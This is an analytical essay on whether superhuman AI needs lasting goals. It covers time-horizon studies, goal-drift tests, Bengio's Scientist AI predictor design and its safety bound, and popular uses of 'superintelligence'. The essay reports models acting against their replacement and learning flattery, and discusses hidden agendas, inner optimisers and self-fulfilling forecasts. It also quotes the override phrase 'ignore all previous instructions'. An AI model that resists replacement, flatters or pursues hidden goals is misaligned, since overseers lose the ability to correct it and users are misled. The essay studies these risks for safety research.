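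METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

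The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to test it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

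Models do act in these tests, and much of what METR measures is how well they act. The 2025 paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The ability to adapt to mistakes also distinguished the flood manager from the gate controller when a gate jammed. Soares was therefore right that long tasks require persistence through obstacles, at least when a system has to do them alone. Time horizons don't measure whether any of that persistence continues after the task ends.

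Progress is slower where nobody can easily check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

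### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think acting will soon matter much more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond them. Human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies, because these lie beyond what people already understand. A system that imitates human reasoning can also inherit its mistakes. If it had been trained on the thought of a few centuries ago, it would have reasoned about physics as people did then, and only experiments could have corrected it.

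"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that AI should learn mostly from its own interaction with the world. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a material's strength, instead of from a person's opinion of its plan. It would also learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh. The paper's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a language a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced about 100 million more by trial and error.

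The argument that there is a limit to what models can learn from human judgement is strong, and the chess experiments support it. But AlphaFold and GraphCast learned from records of the world instead, and neither had to act to get them. If a predictor needed more data, it could output a request for people to collect it, as Karnofsky proposed.

How well that works depends on how much data a system needs. People could not have checked 100 million proofs for AlphaProof, but a proof-checking program can, without giving the system influence over anything else. Genewein and colleagues also expect that developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate through interaction, in simulation and in the real world.

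Silver and Sutton also want systems to pursue aims over very long periods, such as improving someone's health or reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Their evidence supports this part less well, because AlphaProof only had to prove one theorem at a time and learned from a great many separate problems.

### Measuring goals in language models

If training models to act has made them more capable, it might also have made them more goal-directed. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure goal-directedness, but they tested it on simulated agents in a small grid, where they could list every choice. Measuring it in a language model is harder, because a model that fails at a task may lack either the skill or the persistence.

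*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate a model's abilities from how fully it uses them to achieve a goal it has been given. The tasks took place in a simulated world of blocks, where a model might have to measure blocks with an imprecise instrument, work out the best combination and build a tower. The researchers tested each of these skills separately, estimated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compared that estimate with its actual performance.

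For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 50 centimetres high on average, and a model's separate skills would allow one of 90. If the model builds one of 80, it has achieved 30 of the possible 40 centimetres of improvement, or 75%. It might have fallen short because it stopped measuring too soon, even though it could measure well enough to build a taller tower.

Models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did not make full use of their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Instructions that encouraged or discouraged the model changed its goal-directedness only moderately. This suggests that goal-directedness in Everitt's sense is a fairly stable trait that can differ between equally capable models. But the instructions always supplied the goal, so a model could score 100% on every task without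 having any aim of its own.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues came closer to testing lasting goals in a 2025 study of "goal drift". They gave models a goal at the start of a long session and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Every model drifted to some extent. Drift increased as models became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in the session, which suggests that imitation can be enough to make a model lose its goal.

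Arghal and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal inside a model that moved around a grid. They also found that the model's internal information changed as it reasoned. Before reasoning, the model held more information about the layout of the grid, and afterwards it held more about the next move. We would expect this of a system assembling a plan for the task at hand. The experiment could not show whether a goal persists in the model between tasks, because each run supplied a new one.

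### Acting and keeping a goal

Genewein and colleagues think that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but that the most impactful systems will probably be autonomous agents. They therefore doubt the necessity claim and accept something close to the incentive claim. How the tests above bear on this view depends on what each model had to do and who set its goal.

| Test | What the model has to do | How it acts | Source of the aim |
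|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Reason to a number | Writes text | The question |
| TheoPhysEval | Adapt known methods and calculate | Runs programs, may search the web | The question |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and win | Moves in a simulated game | An instruction to win |
| METR's tasks | Finish work that takes people up to days | Changes files, runs programs, recovers from errors | The task description |

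Gwern was right that learning by trial and error would make models much more capable, and that developers would adopt it. The method that worked also fits Gwern's doubts about learning from scratch, since imitation training comes first and supplies most of the knowledge. Models that can act are economically attractive because they save people work. Genewein and colleagues list, for example, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If the model had only given advice, someone would have had to make every change.

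There is therefore good evidence that acting helps, though much of the acting consists of thinking for longer or running a calculation. There is very little evidence that lasting goals help. In every row of the table, a person sets the goal, and the model can drop it when the task ends without lowering its score. To show that superintelligence needs lasting goals, researchers would have to compare equally skilled models with and without a goal that persists across tasks, and none of these studies did.

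Supporters of the necessity claim could point to tasks that models still do badly, such as choosing a research question. Human scientists often choose well because they have cared about a problem for years, and a system that starts afresh with each request has nothing comparable. But these tasks also lack a quick and reliable check, so developers have had little to reward. If models do badly because they lack feedback, they should learn to choose good questions once they can train on a long record of which projects succeeded, even if they forget each project as soon as they have judged it. If they do badly because they lack a lasting goal, that training should leave them well short of scientists, and only systems that stay with a problem for months should catch up.

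## 2025 to 2026: the attempt to build a superhuman predictor without goals

While the leading companies were training models to act, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, set out to build an AI that would only predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) named the design Scientist AI. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps run, is now developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specified the design more fully and gave a mathematical argument for its safety. A working version that surpassed people in every field would refute the claim that superintelligence requires goal-directed agency.

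Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be safe because it displayed plans instead of carrying them out. Bengio's team also worries that the part of a system that does the calculating could acquire goals during training. Imitation training may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects on whoever scores them. Either method could produce what the 2026 paper calls "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

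In the 2025 account, an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities and have no preference among outcomes. Even something slight can count as a preference here. The river town's forecast printer would have no preference between rain and sunshine if the engineers trained it to match the record, but it would have one if they made errors on rainy days count double.

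### Recording who said what

A language model that repeatedly reads "the levee is sound" learns to write that the levee is sound. Scientist AI would instead learn from a record such as "the contractor said in March that the levee was sound", which is true even if the levee leaks. Bengio's team calls this conversion of claims into records contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven theorems remain plain factual statements. Every other statement becomes a record of who said it and when.

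The system then has to estimate whether the levee really is sound. Suppose 90% of such levees are. The contractor, who wants to be paid, calls a sound levee sound 95% of the time and an unsound one sound 80% of the time. The contractor's statement raises the probability only from 90% to about 91%:

0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.914

Approval from an independent inspector who would pass only 10% of unsound levees would raise the probability that the levee is sound to about 99%, but a thousand people repeating the contractor's claim would barely change it.

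The same conversion is supposed to stop the system from adopting people's goals. The system would treat a letter in which someone begs not to be replaced as evidence about that person, not as a pattern to continue. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who types "ignore all previous instructions". The system would record only that somebody wrote those words.

So far, contextualisation is a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. Outside mathematics and science, most text would be recorded as claims people made, so the system would see few plain facts about politics or anyone's intentions. It might then treat "X is true" as meaning "people tend to say X". To prevent this, the design requires the system to estimate whether X is true whenever it explains why someone claimed X. Bengio's team assumes this step works and says experiments should test that assumption.

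### Estimating probabilities, with explanations

The system's answers are meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining prior beliefs with evidence. For a theory of how the world works:

P(theory given the data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data given the theory)

As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the first factor halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, so it favours simpler theories. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally simple and explain the river's history equally well. Under one, opening the north gate has a 60% chance of flooding a farm, and under the other it has none. A model trained in the ordinary way could settle on the second theory and answer 0%, whereas the posterior average is 30%.

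Bengio's team calls such an answer honest because it depends only on the prior, the range of theories considered and the data, but the answer can still be wrong. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible theory, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the result. The Predictor takes a statement and some context, returns a probability, and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

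A second model, the Explainer, generates statements for the Predictor to take into account. Suppose the Predictor's quick estimate is a 95% chance that the levee will hold tonight. The Explainer then generates the statement "the clay core is saturated". The Predictor assigns that a 30% probability, and estimates that the levee has a 50% chance of holding if the core is saturated and 98% if not. The revised estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 84%.

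*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that this second component doesn't have to be neutral, because the Predictor judges whatever it proposes. That would be right for a perfectly consistent Predictor, which would give the same average however the question was broken down. But an imperfect Predictor's answer can depend on which considerations come up, as the change from 95% to 84% shows.

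### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence which model is selected. The weather office could compare versions of its printer on a fixed record of storms, but it could not publish forecasts from three versions for a month and keep the most accurate version, because a forecast can come true by changing what people do. Observations from that month could be used in later training, but only in the same way as any other records.

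The 2026 paper turns this rule into a test of symmetry. The test swaps futures that were equally likely beforehand and leaves the past unchanged. Training must treat a model and its swapped counterpart alike. In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn that into steering to −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which the swap leaves in place. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

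### Predicting an agent and being one

A useful predictor has to understand agents. Suppose the town asks whether a saboteur guarding the levee would report a leak. A language model playing the saboteur might lie and say there is no leak. The Predictor would give the probability that the saboteur lies and, separately, the probability that the levee leaks. It needs a good model of deception, but it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

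The Predictor treats a published forecast as an event that someone causes, so it can also estimate the effects of its own forecasts. It may predict that a high forecast would start a panic, but it would become an agent if it gave a low forecast *in order to* prevent the panic.

A single answer doesn't show whether a prediction is honest or strategic, because an estimate of 5% looks the same either way. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on how developers train it.

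### A forecast that makes itself true

According to Bengio and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke argued in 2017 that even an oracle can count as an agent, because its users act on its answers. An oracle rewarded in training for long-run accuracy could score well by making the world easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses the game on purpose.

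Bank runs show how an accurate forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a run on a bank has a probability of 0.05 if the published forecast is low and 0.9 if it is high. (These figures are invented.) A consistent forecast has to remain correct after people have read it:

published forecast = probability of the event, given that this forecast is published

Both 0.05 and 0.9 satisfy this, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. A method that rewarded forecasts for coming true would still favour the one with the lower expected squared error, which is q × (1 − q) for a forecast of q that is correct on average. This is 0.0475 for the low forecast and 0.09 for the high one, so here the reward favours the low forecast, which makes a run unlikely. But if a high forecast made a run 99% likely, its expected error would be only 0.0099, and training would favour a predictor whose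 forecast causes the run.

Consequence-invariant training removes this reward. The Predictor estimates what would happen under each forecast, and the scaffold chooses between the forecasts using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one that makes harm less likely. The system still selects outputs for their effects, but that preference is now in the scaffold's ordinary code.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the response it causes. Suppose the town lowers its reservoir whenever the published chance of a flood is 50% or more, which reduces the actual chance from 60% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast with the smallest mismatch. Here that would be just under 50%, and the town would leave the reservoir full. Two conditional forecasts, "60% if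 you do nothing and 10% if you lower the reservoir", would be much more useful to the town.

The 2025 proposal also suggests asking how likely the event would be if nobody saw the answer. This removes the forecast's influence, but the system has to reason correctly about a situation that will not occur, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. If the data rule out the imagined situation, its probability is zero and every answer fits equally well.

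### Checking answers before release

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause serious harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

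The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, and going from 1% to 30% adds 3.75, so a threshold of 1 would allow the first and block the second. But ten releases that each added 0.7 would raise the risk from 1% to about 92% if their effects accumulated. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could be unacceptable together, and say that designers must check the total separately.

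The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for toxin recipes but not for flood warnings, because people could drown without them. The paper leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Even with honest data and a neutral objective, training might by chance produce a Predictor that repeatedly understates some danger. The 2026 paper calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. Its main theorem says:

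chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, sort untrained, randomly initialised Predictors by their loss, which here measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss. C is the most that training can multiply the share at any level. Comparing Predictors with similar losses separates two things that training might do, making them more accurate and making them more dangerous. These numbers are invented:

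| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Most that training multiplies it | Highest share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Medium | 4 in a billion | 50 | 1 in 5 million |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

R is 4 in a billion and C is 1,000, so the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 4 in a million, or 1 in 250,000. This bound is higher than any figure in the last column because it combines the largest share with the largest multiplier, which occur at different levels. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

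The proof is short if one accepts that C is finite, so whether the bound is reassuring depends on the reasons for expecting C and R to be small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

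Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. Suppose one Predictor in 100,000 has wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone, and this mistake alone produces all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share is then at least 1 in 100,000, however many users there are. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would clash with other evidence.

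The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous ones. It could still favour them by accident if whatever lowers the loss also tends to make Predictors dangerous. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

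A simpler result doesn't need C. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe in the limit if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This result doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor partway through training.

### Assumptions and exclusions

Together, the accuracy and safety arguments need all of the following:

- The data reveal more and more about how the world works, and nobody has selected them to cause a particular outcome.
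- At least one theory the system can express is correct, and the laws behind future events are the ones behind past events.
- Contextualisation works, and the system understands factual statements as people intend them.
- Training brings the Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior on the questions people actually ask.
- The posterior recognises the relevant dangers well enough to be safe behind the guardrail.
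- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common.

The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside a single Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, unintentional mistakes that cause harm, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

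### Could goals arise inside it anyway?

A network that learns to predict planners may have to learn how to plan. Some researchers worry that training could turn this ability into an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues an aim the training never specified.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two replies to the concern that a predictor could develop a hidden agenda. First, a theory that contains a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, and ten extra bits make its prior probability 1,024 times lower. Second, the network can't use the same computation for both scheming and prediction, so scheming would make it less accurate.

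The first reply concerns the theories the system considers, but an inner optimiser would be in the network's weights. A network that can already simulate a schemer might need few changes to behave like one. The 2026 paper applies the safety bound to this case. Whatever the cause, the network would have to give wrong answers in a coordinated pattern, and the paper argues that such patterns are rare and that training doesn't reward them.

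A Predictor can't improve its score by pursuing an outcome in the world, so it is less likely to develop goals than a model trained to act. This doesn't rule out goals appearing as a by-product.

A related worry is that the Predictor might have learned something that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The design helps in part because the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor has to assign each one a probability. A false reassurance about the levee would then have to fit with the answers about clay, water pressure and past repairs, and training penalises inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the system can't put into words might never be revealed. For that remaining risk, they again rely on coordinated errors being rare.

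### Would it keep up with agents?

The designers of Scientist AI argue that it could be highly capable, starting from the observation that rules are often much simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Scientist AI would generate practice questions from its own theories, much as AlphaGo generated practice games, so it would need less real-world data. But a system that has to learn its theories, instead of being given the rules, can learn wrong ones and then practise on questions that contain their errors. The designers acknowledge in the 2025 proposal that such methods have done less well where the model of the world had to be learned.

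The 2026 paper also argues that the Predictor would keep all of a language model's abilities. One could recover the language model's predictions by asking the Predictor for the probability that the next word of a text is "river", then "lake", and so on. The paper calls this an unverified engineering requirement. If it holds, a short program could also turn the Predictor into a simulator in Janus's sense, including characters that have goals.

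*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, argues that such a system would always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. It also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting or making causal assumptions. In the river town, for example, floods are more common on days when the gates are open, because the gates open in heavy rain. Someone who saw only the town's records of gates and floods might conclude that open gates cause floods.

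The point about causes is right, but people can take the actions themselves, as with Karnofsky's tool. They could open the gates on days chosen by a coin toss and add the results to the data. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would suggest the experiments it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results, a test yields one bit of information, which is enough to decide between them, while a test on which they agree yields none. People would then run the test, which would cause the delay that Gwern complained about.

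Appendix C.1 of the 2026 paper addresses the broader objection that a competitive AI must search for information, use tools and adapt as it goes. It assigns these activities to the scaffold. The scaffold may search a database or run a simulation if this makes the current answer more accurate, and the Predictor receives the result as information. If a learned component chooses the tools, its training should reward more accurate predictions, not effects on the world.

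This approach could still let the system learn from a great deal of mathematics and code, because the results of programs and proofs count as facts. But it rules out training the Predictor on the consequences of its own actions, the method that has taught recent models to recover from mistakes in long tasks. The scaffold would have to supply that skill, and the paper leaves the design of such scaffolds to later work.

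Fornasiere and colleagues do not report a trained Predictor in their 2026 paper. They describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The paper therefore contains no test of the claim that a system built this way could match the best agents, let alone surpass people in every field.

### Is the whole system an agent?

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch to fix a fault. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and written safety rules would determine whether the installation goes ahead.

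Such a system selects actions for their expected effects, so it is an agent. According to the 2026 paper as well, the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. How much the separation helps depends on what the scaffold contains. If it is a hand-written loop, like the river-town engineer's, people can read the goal and change it. But in the paper's design, a scaffold can also call an untrusted model that is itself an agent, with the Predictor checking its proposals. That model's goals may be hidden in its weights, and the safety bound doesn't cover them.

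A superhuman Predictor would refute the necessity claim even if it were part of such a system. But the plan to attach it to an agent supports the incentive claim, since even people who set out to avoid agency expect users to want it. The plan also makes safety depend on the Predictor's ability. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a Predictor that was less capable than the agents could not reliably guard against them.

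## 1988 to 2026: what "transcendence" and "superintelligence" lead the public to expect

Bengio's team describes its planned AI as a predictor, but most people hear about superhuman AI in more exciting language. In popular books and films, "transcendence" means that AI, or humanity through AI, will pass beyond human limits into a higher state. Zhang and colleagues made a much smaller claim when they used the word for chess networks that played better than the people they had learned from.

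### From machine children to a waking universe

The roboticist Hans Moravec did much to popularise the idea. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years, and described the world they would bring about as "postbiological" or even "supernatural". His 1999 book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* gives a timetable, based on the falling price of computing, in which robots match lizards by about 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040. Later, their descendants spread through space. Moravec treats these machines as humanity's heirs, which implies that they would eventually make their own decisions.

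The inventor Ray Kurzweil put people at the center of the story. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, he predicts that people will merge with their machines, and he dates the Singularity to 2045. He divides history into six epochs, starting with physics and chemistry and ending with a universe that "wakes up". In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, a scientist's mind grows ever more powerful inside a computer after his body dies. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has the plainer subtitle *When We Merge with AI*.

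To claim that a program outperforms people, one has to name a task and a way of measuring success. AlphaFold outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, and nobody concludes from this that it is moving towards anything. One can say that AI "transcends" people without naming a task, and the word suggests a rise to a higher state, usually by a single subject, whether that is the machines, humanity or the universe. Readers can easily infer that an AI that keeps rising is trying to rise, and so has a goal, although nobody has argued that it does. Drexler's picture of AI research, in which a whole field improves without a "self" that improves, is closer to how the systems have actually got better.

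Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others had reproduced the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both groups of writers describe people as unhappy with a divided world and their own frail bodies, and predict that people will enter a perfect new world in better bodies. Geraci also argued that these promises brought robotics and AI public prestige and helped researchers win funding.

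Kurzweil had already answered this kind of comparison in 2005. He wrote that his view came from understanding, not faith, and that he had begun studying technological trends for a practical reason, to time his own inventions. He has a point, since a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct, and computing did get enormously cheaper, as he and Moravec had predicted. But the price trend alone supports only a conclusion about prices. Further evidence could show that cheaper computing leads to machines that do particular kinds of work better than people. It is hard to say what evidence would show that the result was a *higher state*, which is the part of the story Geraci found in the older texts.

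### One word for assistants, rivals and weather models

"Superintelligence" is a more modest term than "transcendence", because most formal definitions require only performance. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) describes it to general readers as, broadly, anything more intelligent than humans. It treats autonomy as a separate question, and notes that a highly automated system can still leave people a great deal of control.

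Company leaders soon used the word for products they were planning. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. His phrase gives the change a direction but leaves out the people causing it, although Altman runs one of the companies involved. In July Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help users achieve their own goals. In November Microsoft announced a team to build what it called humanist superintelligence, which would serve people within set limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

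Opponents adopted the word too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Bengio signed the statement.

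Two American politicians, Sanders and Casar, then tried to put a ban into law with a bill that ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) dates to 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system needs to meet only one. The first is matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and the second is being capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". Neither test requires the system to want anything. The first test also covers a system that people could "easily" modify to reach that level, which is a sensible precaution if Tallinn was right that a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent.

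Six days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order changes the name but not the technologies covered. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

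| Use of the word | Would the river town's forecast printer count? | Where the goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2025 | No | The user |
| Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | No | Left open |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | No | People, who also limit the system's autonomy |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | No | Left open |
| Executive order, September 2026 | Yes | People, by definition |

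Unlike the other sources, the order applies the term "super intelligence" even to a program that predicts tomorrow's rain, when a federal agency writes about it. That includes the learned weather model that NOAA introduced in 2025. Under the legal definition, people also set the objectives, so the official American meaning of "super intelligence" is now close to that of a tool.

Few people will read the definition of "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the president's explanation that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", and perhaps sometimes "too super". The same article mentions a White House competition for children to explore "super intelligence" and a renewed call from Sanders to ban superintelligence. The two sides mean different things, but their terms differ only in spacing and capitalization,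 so they sound the same. Someone who learned the word from the White House could reasonably think that Sanders's ban would cover weather forecasting.

Usage inside the government is also mixed. According to Giella, the State Department calls one of its programmes an effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order appeared beneath a website menu that still had the item "Lead the World in AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model at or near superintelligence.

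Meta's own use of the word has also shifted. In Zuckerberg's letter, superintelligence was an assistant with no goals except its user's. In late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Giella reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". No accepted scale defines what "1000x" means here, and Wang doesn't say whether such a system would take control or people would give it away. "Handover" suggests that people would give it away, which would be a decision by companies and governments.

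### Names that promise too much

The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this habit as early as 1976, in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers of the time liked to name parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, and McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, readers will tend to believe that it understands, and so will the researcher. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did some part of understanding. His best-known example was the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that could solve some puzzles. He thought "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a fairer name and caused much less excitement.

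By this standard, "superintelligence" is a fair name for a goal but a bad one for a product. Safer-sounding names can be wishful too. "Scientist AI" is so far the name of a design only. Calling one of its components the Explainer doesn't make its explanations true. "Tool" is also a wishful mnemonic if nobody has checked what the software does when it has access to other computers.

Bengio (2026) defends a kind of language that McDermott might have disliked. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post about recent incidents, he writes that AI systems "seek" and "try" to do things. He explains that this is shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that he isn't claiming the systems are conscious or have human-like intentions. After trial-and-error training, a system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming, so describing it as pursuing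 whatever its training rewarded lets people predict what it will do. Bengio adds that the alternative is jargon that would confuse most readers, and that his wording doesn't excuse the companies, which chose to train their systems this way.

Saying that a model "seeks approval" takes Dennett's intentional stance, but it also summarises how developers trained the model and what it then did. That makes it better than a wishful name like UNDERSTAND, which described what a programmer hoped for before the program had done anything. Bengio gives the example of flattery. People who rate answers often prefer the ones they want to hear, so a model rewarded for high ratings learns to flatter. The word "seeks" leads us to expect flattery on new subjects as well, which a list of past answers would not.

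Bengio goes further in the post and recommends anticipating what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. He uses this to explain signs of self-preservation. But if "seek" is only shorthand for behaving as if pursuing what training rewarded, it doesn't imply that a system will protect itself. We say that a plant seeks sunlight without expecting it to resist being uprooted. The conclusion also requires assuming that the system plans well, that it keeps pursuing the same thing in unfamiliar situations, and that staying in operation would help it do so. These assumptions may well be true of some systems, and Bengio cites cases in which models acted against being replaced. But they need evidence of their own, and the word "seek" makes that easy to forget.

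### Do the words change what people think?

Critics of human-like language usually assume that it misleads people. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few experiments to change only the system's name. Each of 397 participants, most of them British, saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and learned nothing else about the system. They rated it on six properties and then judged how well it would do thirteen tasks compared with a person.

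People saw "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as harder for humans to control than a "computer program" or even a "robot". The choice of term accounted for about 14% of the variation in each rating. But it made no significant difference to how well people thought the system would do, compared with a human, at diagnosing illness, predicting the weather or any of the other tasks.

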